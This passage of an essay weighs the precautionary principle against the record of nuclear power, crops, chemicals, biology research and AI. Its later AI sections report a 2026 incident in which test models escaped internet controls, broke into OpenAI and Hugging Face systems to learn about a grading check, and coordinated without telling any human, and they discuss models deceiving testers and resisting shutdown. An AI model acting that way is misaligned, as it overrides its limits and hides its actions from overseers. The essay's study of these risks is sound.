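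He compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual rate at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a very crude ceiling based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. With 8 billion people at risk, a 1 in 10 million chance still means 800 expected deaths, which Kent would consider far too many.

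Price is right that a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but "taking a danger seriously" could mean anything from paying for research to banning a technology. A small chance is a reasonable basis for research, which is cheap, but it is harder to justify a ban that way, because a ban can itself lead to a catastrophe, as in the virus example. The principle also needs something like Hopster's first test, or people could use it to demand action on 5G. Price relies on expert concern to separate credible dangers from imaginary ones, though he acknowledges that major figures are on both sides of the dispute about AI.

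For many people in that dispute, the exact threshold hardly matters. A 1% chance of extinction from AI is 100,000 times Price's ceiling, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 is still 1,000 times the ceiling. People who hold either estimate should take the danger seriously, but they could reasonably disagree about how much benefit to give up to reduce it.

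## What has caution cost and saved with earlier technologies?

People who refuse a technology can only guess at the benefit they are giving up, but researchers can sometimes measure it afterwards. Some of the most detailed measurements concern nuclear power, because Japan and Germany both closed working reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

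After an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant to melt down, Japan stopped all its nuclear power stations. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity in response, and that more of them died in very cold weather. It attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

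They conclude that halting nuclear power contributed to more deaths than the accident did. Whether that is right depends partly on which deaths are counted as caused by the accident. Japanese officials have attributed only one death to its radiation. The evacuation was far more dangerous, especially for elderly patients, and the official count of deaths from the disaster's aftermath in Fukushima Prefecture later passed 2,300. Some of those people would have died because of the earthquake and tsunami even without the nuclear accident. The evacuation was also a precaution against radiation, so some of the deaths it caused were arguably due to caution too.

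The government could have closed reactors and still avoided the deaths from cold by helping people pay for heating. Germany's main loss was harder to prevent, because it came from burning coal.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that loss at about $12 billion a year. They trained a machine learning model on data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019 to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced every hour if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even allowing for faster investment in renewables (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*).

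More than 70% of the estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout came from deaths caused by local air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* gives the pollution cost as $8.7 billion, or about $8 million per death. The total would be lower if the researchers valued years of life lost instead of deaths, because air pollution mostly kills older people. The version Jarvis and his co-authors published in 2022 gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

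A rough calculation supports them. In 2016, the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about 21.5 trillion yen, then roughly €175 billion. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the German closures would break even only if they prevented an accident of that size every 22 to 58 years. About ten reactors had closed by 2019, so the yearly chance of such an accident at each one would have to be between 1 in 220 and 1 in 580. By then, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 18,000 reactor-years, with two disasters on that scale, or one per 9,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a German accident would have to cost at least 15 times as much as Fukushima for the closures to break even.

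Two accidents are too few to show how bad the worst one could be, and the calculation ignores risk aversion. But many people have also died because of caution. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a United Nations-led group projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Other projections, which include people who received much smaller doses, are several times higher. At 1,100 deaths a year, pollution from the German closures would kill 4,000 people in under four years.

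Supporters of the phase-out also count its effects outside Germany. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the closures sped up German investment in renewables, which made clean technology cheaper worldwide. On this view, the closures did not increase carbon emissions overall. The objection is reasonable, because a model of German power plants would miss emissions cuts in other countries. But it needs an estimate of how much of the worldwide fall in prices came from the closures rather than from Germany's existing subsidies.

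Carbon emissions may also be the smaller part of Germany's loss from phasing out nuclear power. *Nuclear phase-out* describes a simulation by Knopf and colleagues in which running the reactors until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tons of carbon dioxide, less than a tenth of Germany's emissions in a typical year of the 2010s. Cheaper renewables abroad would not undo the harm to Germans who had already breathed the polluted air.

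The losses caused by caution are much harder to estimate for countries that never built the reactors they had planned. In the United States, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by September 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, emphasise high borrowing costs and weak demand for electricity as reasons for the delays. Regulation also raised construction costs, and building fewer plants gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. A study that blamed caution for every unbuilt reactor would exaggerate the losses it caused.

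### Golden Rice and the price of delay

The best-known estimate for a crop has the same difficulty. Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, a lack of which can blind or kill children. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade.

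In an option-value model, the Indian government's long wait made sense only if it perceived the costs of approval to be at least about $199 million a year. This doesn't show that the government believed the danger was that large, since it may simply have feared opponents of genetic engineering.

Anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and development researcher Dominic Glover dispute the idea that activists kept a finished product from the poor. The first version of Golden Rice contained little beta-carotene. In 2014, the International Rice Research Institute reported that a later version yielded less than local varieties in field trials. If farmers would not have planted it, early approval would have saved few children. Defenders of the rice reply that strict rules on field trials also slowed the breeding.

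The 1.4 million figure is therefore best read as the loss the delay would have caused if the rice had been ready and people had eaten it. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 until the developers could prove the rice safe. Anyone who shares the fear of Taleb and colleagues that engineered crops could cause ruin would accept that burden of proof, while someone who sees a nutritious crop with a limited downside would ask how many children go without it in the meantime.

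### Warnings that came early and action that came late

Delay in restricting a product already on sale can do just as much harm. British factory inspectors reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the resulting deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the fibres, in the hundreds of thousands. The disease usually appears decades after exposure, so deaths continue for many years after people stop using asbestos.

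The warning about leaded petrol was even clearer. Workers died of lead poisoning while making the additive in 1924, and public health scientists warned the following year that exhaust fumes might slowly poison whole cities. American regulators did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is extrapolated from limited data, but studies of children's blood lead levels and intelligence leave little doubt that lead did great damage.

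Governments moved faster against CFCs. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries agreed to limit them. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013), the benefits include about 20 million cases of skin cancer and 130 million cataracts avoided, plus a climate benefit of €2,150 billion over two decades, at an assumed €10 per ton of carbon dioxide. These figures come from models, because nobody can observe a world in which CFC use kept growing.

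West Germany began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many other countries followed. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and withheld approval. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but the official American count was 17, mostly from samples that doctors had handed out. We can see how much harm Kelsey's caution prevented only because other countries sold the drug.

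### How many alarms are false?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection published in 2001 and 2013, is the best-known attempt to learn from cases like these. The first volume has 14 case studies, all of harms that people recognised but did not act on in time. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but considered none of the examples suitable.

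Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap in the second volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later science gave high confidence (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist.

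Only four cases passed:

- In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977, American rules required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which officials wrongly believed could cause cancer in people.
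- American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their count of four in 88 does not measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. The 88 were cases alleged to be false alarms, not a sample of all precautions. Of the other 84, only about a third were real dangers, and in another third the science was still uncertain or disputed.

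The definition also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If a regulator bans a harmless product before anyone has used it much, scientists may never collect enough evidence to show that it is harmless.

The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, objected on the website Cambridge Network that the definition excludes any scare that never led to regulation. Its best example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, which frightened parents into refusing vaccination although health agencies continued to recommend it. The group says the agency listed the vaccine among the unresolved cases, but Hansen and Tickner call the scare an unregulated alarm and report that large studies found no link. The objection is still reasonable, since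 a false warning can hurt children even if no government acts on it. But the MMR case is a poor argument against regulators, because they ignored the warning.

The sociologist Allan Mazur examined the warnings in 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, whether or not regulators had acted on them, and judged 18 true and 13 false, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were more often true than those from officials or campaigners, but the amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. Mazur took his cases from a list published in 1977, before the science had settled many of them, so hindsight had less influence on which ones he studied. However, his sample included only warnings that had become controversial.

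Caution can be worthwhile even when 42% of warnings are false alarms. With 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, acting on every warning would be worthwhile on average if the harm from acting on each false alarm were less than about 1.4 times the benefit of acting on a true one. Cheap measures against serious harms easily meet this condition, but a ban on a major source of electricity may not.

The swine flu programme also shows why acting on what turns out to be a false alarm can be reasonable. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a new strain similar to the 1918 flu, and one had died. As far as officials knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines. If vaccination could have prevented a loss similar to the $3.9 billion cost of the 1968 pandemic, a 3.5% chance of a pandemic would have been enough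 to justify the money. This calculation leaves out the people the vaccination campaign harmed, some of whom died.

One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have kept the option to vaccinate without exposing 40 million people to side effects. A few officials rejected the idea because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some evidence: in 1957, only about a quarter of the doses reached people before the outbreaks became massive. Which policy was better depended on how fast nurses could give injections as well as on the chance of a pandemic.

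Regulators can sometimes reduce a danger without giving up much. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from deadly botulism, can also form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators kept nitrites legal but required producers to use less of them and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

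### Research that scientists chose to stop

In the early 1970s, biologists faced a danger that nobody had seen, unlike the nitrites in bacon, which regulators could measure and adjust. Biologists had learned to move genes between species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some planned to put genes from tumour viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If the modified bacteria escaped and spread cancer, there might be no way to recall them.

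In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. The riskier permitted experiments required secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits.

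The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into formal guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested one of the main fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. This was much less likely to cause infection than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

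The possible benefits of recombinant DNA research were very large, although nobody in 1974 could have calculated the value of an industry that did not yet exist. The first pause probably gave up little of that value, because it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The rules that followed were more burdensome. In 1978, a Harvard team had to take its insulin work to a military research site in England to find a secure enough laboratory. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but later dismissed the fears behind it. He may have been right about the danger, but the tests that supported him came after the pause.

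In a more recent case, 38 scientists called for restraint with no planned end. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but they warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that somebody might be able to within a few decades. Most of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. For example, proteins in every known organism use left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

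The signatories feared that immune systems would largely fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because immune defences work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules. Bacteria-killing viruses and many other natural enemies would probably fail for the same reason. A mirror bacterium that could live on nutrients that have no handedness might then spread through people, animals and plants. The signatories, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

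| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | New infectious or cancer-causing microbes | Bacteria that most natural defences cannot stop |
| Benefit at stake | Very large: new medicines and basic research | Modest for whole organisms, larger for mirror molecules |
| What scientists asked others to stop | Certain experiments | Creating any mirror organism |
| What they would still allow | Most other genetic research | Making mirror molecules for medicine |
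| When restraint should end | After a meeting to agree on safeguards | Only if evidence shows that the danger is not real |

The case for caution is unusually strong for mirror cells because we would lose little by not creating them. Mirror-image drugs could be useful, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell.

It is difficult to decide where research on mirror molecules should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, could make long mirror molecules for medicine more cheaply, but it would also remove an important obstacle to building a mirror cell. Scientists debated such limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A voluntary agreement also depends on every capable laboratory respecting it, which will be harder to achieve as the methods become cheaper.

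In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people refuse valuable technologies quite often. Her examples include human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She also mentions that American regulators kept vaccines against strep A bacteria out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infections killed about 500,000 people a year. Nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, so we can't tell how many of those deaths it would have prevented.

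Her list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever they can, but it doesn't show that they were right to refuse. It is also hard to tell how tempted they were, since the benefits of geoengineering, for instance, would have gone to the public, with no company earning more than a small share.

### Evidence that nobody can collect

When caution prevents a harm, it also tends to prevent the evidence that it was needed. If the Asilomar rules prevented an epidemic, the historical record would look the same as if there had never been a danger. A harmless technology that people abandoned early is just as hard to recognise, because nobody used it for long enough to show that it was safe. Both kinds of case are missing from lists of late lessons and false alarms, so counting the cases on those lists does not show whether people have been too careful or too careless.

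The thalidomide comparison worked because one country held back while others did not. For Germany's reactors, researchers could model the comparison because they had plenty of data on how coal plants behave. Neither method would work for a technology that could end civilisation everywhere, because no country would be unaffected and nobody has data on how often civilisations end.

A history without ruinous technologies is weak evidence that new ones carry no risk of ruin. Even if one new technology in 1,000 were ruinous, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 was.

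Survivorship makes the problem worse, as it did in the collider debate. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets adopted a technology that had an even chance of killing everyone on each planet, about 500 planets would still have historians afterwards, all of whom could truthfully write that no technology had ever destroyed their world. Historians on 1,000 planets where the technology was harmless would write the same thing, so a reader couldn't tell from that statement alone which group their planet belonged to.

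Smaller accidents and near misses are more informative because people survive to count them. Reactor engineers learned from Three Mile Island, where the core partly melted but little radiation escaped, and flu researchers can study outbreaks that died out. Small failures can teach us about large ones when both have similar causes. There are no small failures of mirror bacteria to study, and producing one would require building the organism.

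## Where do comparisons between AI and earlier technologies fail?

The record of past caution is a good guide to AI only if AI resembles the technologies in that record. People who distrust warnings about AI often compare it to nuclear power, whose opponents also predicted disaster.

### The nuclear power analogy

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares opposition to AI with earlier opposition to nuclear power. He was working on AI safety at OpenAI, and people kept telling him that the company was risking humanity's future. He replied that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s had also felt sure they were saving the world. He argued that by tying reactors up in bureaucracy, they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis.

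This is mainly an argument against certainty, and Aaronson applies it to his own example, adding that the story might change again, for instance if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age. One of his readers objected that many activists must have expected oil to run out soon, so they couldn't have foreseen what would happen. That may excuse the activists, but it also supports Aaronson, since people judging AI today, including those confident that it is safe, could be missing something just as important.

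Aaronson also suggested a rough standard, asking whether curiosity should outweigh fear until chatbots do at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This standard works for products whose faults show up a few at a time, but technology Q would also pass, with its 99% chance of a small gain and 1% chance of losing nearly everything.

Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that he agreed about nuclear power, but that specific knowledge of a case can override the general record. His example was Osama bin Laden opening a laboratory to make a supervirus. Bin Laden could truthfully say that exaggerated fears of progress have often killed more people than progress has, but nobody would have to let him continue. Alexander saw a weakness in this reply, because opponents of every technology may have a story about why the one they oppose is special. This was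 partly why he went on to his betting argument.

Aaronson doesn't think the nuclear analogy proves AI safe. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 160 million expected deaths, compared with up to 4,000 in the United Nations-led projection for Chernobyl. His case for continuing AI development "with extreme caution" therefore has to rest on something other than the nuclear analogy. He thinks AI is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

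### Which past cases count?

"Technology" includes ploughs, vaccines and nerve gas, so its overall record is weak evidence about any one technology. People who favour technology in general can oppose a particular technology without contradicting themselves, as most do with chemical weapons. Someone who relies on the overall record can answer that people tend to be too pessimistic about new inventions, and that the record helps correct this bias as long as strong evidence can override it.

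The choice of reference class largely decides the answer, which is a problem for both sides. AI is software, and software has never come close to destroying humanity. It is also a general-purpose technology like electricity, a potential weapon, and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent. Each description is accurate enough, and the historical record doesn't show which one to use. Alexander's supervirus laboratory is a reference class too, and he picked it because its danger is obvious.

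Bayes' rule shows how much the choice matters. It multiplies the odds of ruin in the reference class by how many times more likely the specific evidence is if the technology is ruinous than if it isn't. The table gives the resulting chance of ruin.

| Share of the reference class that is ruinous | Evidence equally likely either way | Evidence 10 times likelier if ruinous | Evidence 100 times likelier if ruinous |
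|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% |

If opponents of every technology tell equally convincing stories, those stories belong in the first column and change nothing. Alexander needs to identify features of AI that people would not also find in harmless technologies. Several candidates have come up repeatedly, and the best test of them is the strongest argument that AI is not exceptional.

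### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually and that people can control it by the usual means. They call AI "normal" in this sense, but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. The last step is slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

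Change is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be acceptably safe.

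In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor stress that giving people access to a product is different from diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

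AI as Normal Technology gives other examples of slow adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million users after about two months, but apparently only 200 million a year later. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are good evidence that people were slow to change how they worked in the first years of chatbots, though adoption may have sped up since. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a system can do great harm before most firms have found a use for it.

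Their argument about safety is largely separate. Many researchers concentrate on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on controls outside the system, most of them borrowed from other kinds of engineering:

- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it passes a set limit, as stock exchanges do with trading.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what it needs for its task.
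- Designers can make important actions reversible, and alert a human when something unusual happens.

In their 2025 guide, they write that controlling AI without alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard. They acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. Even then, they expect limits outside the system to remain, such as the time that experiments on people take.

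### Hidden failures

Alexander says that AI differs from other technologies because a faulty AI might pretend to work while it waited for a chance to do damage. Alexander also says that all other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, but this is too strong. Asbestos and leaded petrol did unseen damage for decades. Faults in ordinary software can also be hidden. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital program for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

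An AI system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well only then, so good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. This would be a new kind of failure. Asbestos, for example, is equally dangerous whether or not anyone is testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

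An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence bearing on both views. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

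Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and a few days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). The news prompted Anthropic, another AI developer, to check its own models, and it found three earlier incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026, *Fragments*) compares these escapes to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

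These failures went unnoticed mostly because nobody was looking. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that software for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI wasn't running it during the tests. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary controls can work, but not the assumption that companies will reliably use them. We can also learn little from these incidents about a system that could deceive people who were watching closely, since these agents left a long written record.

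The tests also raise a problem for the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. The main model in the July attack was one that OpenAI used only internally. They could answer that connecting agents to shared computers is already a kind of deployment, but then slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not protect against such risks.

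### Copies that fail together

Two copies of an AI model are more alike than two cars of the same make, because the copies have identical weights. A situation that makes one copy misbehave will probably make the others misbehave in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor want many different AI models in use partly for this reason. They point to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

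Copying also has advantages. A developer can correct every copy of a model within hours, while a car recall takes months or years. Tests on one copy also give information about all the others. Identical copies are therefore safer than varied ones if somebody finds the fault in time, but more dangerous otherwise.

AI agents can also communicate, unlike ovens with a shared design flaw. About 1,200 agents took part in the July operation, using a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. Fowler cites the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that none of them checked with a human. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent was extremely unlikely to tell anyone or, more plausibly, the copies shared habits and influenced one another.

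Agents can fail to report a problem without plotting to hide it. If their training rewards them for finishing tasks, they may never have learned to report one. Different training can produce quite different behaviour. To investigate its own incidents, Anthropic studied a model that it had trained on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a high score. According to MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), an earlier version of the model and several public models were less badly misaligned. A fault that affects every copy of one model may therefore not affect other models, although models trained in similar ways could still share it.

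### Systems that resist correction

A dam that might burst does not resist when engineers drain its reservoir, but some researchers fear that an AI system with a goal would treat anyone trying to change it or switch it off as an obstacle. In a famous thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible seizes all the world's resources to make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give much power to an AI that pursued one goal at any cost. If a shop robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Aaronson is sceptical that advanced AI would behave this way. He notes that people can describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful, as predicting the next word, as both, or as neither.

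The shop robot is an easy case because it misbehaves openly. A system that did minor jobs well but would act differently once it had more power would pass every stage of this selection process. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply about resistance therefore works only if people can also detect deception.

The July agents did get past barriers built to contain them. But investigators who went through about 1,300 transcripts found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Their account contains no sign of a plan to gain power or avoid being switched off. The episode shows that a narrow aim, such as passing a test, can be enough to make agents break through a control, but it doesn't show how a more capable system would respond to an attempt to shut it down.

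Resistance to correction has precedents in biology. Bacteria evolve ways to survive antibiotics, and insects become resistant to pesticides, without intending to. Someone who classes AI with living things rather than machines will expect control to be a continuing struggle, not a problem that engineers can solve once.

### Learning from accidents

Cars, aircraft and reactors became safer because engineers studied crashes and near misses. Aaronson thinks AI safety may turn out to be broadly continuous with aviation and nuclear safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety and commercial success have gone together in self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

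So far, AI failures have been small enough to learn from. The opposing view is that the first serious failure might leave nobody able to do so, and that could be true of the worst ones. 80,000 Hours, which has long treated loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, acknowledges in its guide *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents it covers did no significant damage. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by pausing its riskiest tests, isolating its systems better and asking testers to check the network boundaries before every run. Reactor operators responded in much the same way after Three Mile Island.

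Learning also requires people to identify the right cause. Anthropic revised its explanation within weeks, after concluding that both the badly configured tests and its models' training had contributed. If developers correct only the misbehaviour they can see, the remaining faults may be harder to see.

Even people who consider the July incident ordinary disagree about the remedy. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, blames poor management, which could be corrected. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who meant an accident that is bound to happen eventually in a complex system whose parts quickly affect one another. Perrow thought that better management could not prevent such accidents and concluded that people should abandon nuclear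 power. Calling an accident "normal" in his sense is therefore a reason for more caution.

### The danger of power itself

All four differences concern AI that goes wrong. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks that people who argue about them may overlook the main danger. A perfectly obedient system could still do enormous damage if it obeyed a doomsday cult. He therefore asks how much power AI gives to its user or to itself.

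Nielsen takes up an argument that the mathematician John von Neumann made in 1955, mostly about nuclear weapons and control of the climate. Von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen particularly fears what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple set of instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects that people will eventually discover some, and that AI far more capable than humans would make this happen sooner.

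He compares this to the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the bomb would never go off and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. To anyone who didn't know the new physics, it seemed absurd that bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

AI is not the only technology whose benefits and harms come from the same source. The same is true of dams. AI differs mainly in how many fields it might affect at once. Aaronson accepts that AI's benefits and harms are linked, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that if AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, it is like every earlier technology in important respects. If it does become that powerful, it will first have become extremely impressive, and people will have had the chance to use its abilities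 well.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Nielsen that power matters more than intelligence, but they expect defenders to gain power too. They also think developers can't build a model that nobody can misuse. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as spam filters, secure browsers and, for biological weapons, checks on who buys dangerous materials and equipment.

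Checks on buyers will work only if a future recipe requires something that sellers can recognise as dangerous. Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. He thinks the only protection against these might be to hold back the research that leads to them.

He does not argue in detail that dominant recipes exist, and he explains why doing so is hard. If people can describe a route to disaster today, finding it doesn't require superhuman AI, and anyone who could describe a convincing route would be wise not to publish it. These are good reasons for silence, but they leave a sceptic with little to examine. The atomic bomb shows that nature can hold destructive surprises, but not that any of them will be cheap, simple and impossible to defend against.

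### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Many of their recommendations, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection, and more technical experts in government, would help whether or not they are right about AI. They also recommend wide access to powerful models, including models that anyone can download and modify. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would widen access cautiously and be ready to change course.

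They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. They think it is unenforceable because the knowledge has already spread, and that it would leave society dependent on a few models and companies, so that one leak or shared flaw could affect everyone. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that during the July attack, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. This gives their view only limited support, because a restriction can include exceptions for defenders, and the attacker was itself a powerful model.

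They also object to restriction on philosophical grounds. They argue that extinction risk estimates for AI have no sound basis, because there is no useful reference class of similar disasters and no precise model of how one would happen. They do use history to predict how fast AI will spread, but that is easier to defend because there are several past general-purpose technologies to learn from and no past case of human extinction. They believe governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

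"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, where more observation would do little to make the probability more certain.

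Research on such a risk is clearly worthwhile, but the comparison also shows when restraint might be needed. Astronomers could wait because they had seven years and knew that telescope observations would settle the question in time. With AI, nobody knows whether we will have decisive evidence before the danger arrives. In the earlier example of choosing between adopting a technology now and waiting to learn the truth, waiting was valuable because the risk was speculative and the possible loss was large and permanent.

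### Ordinary effects and exceptional tails

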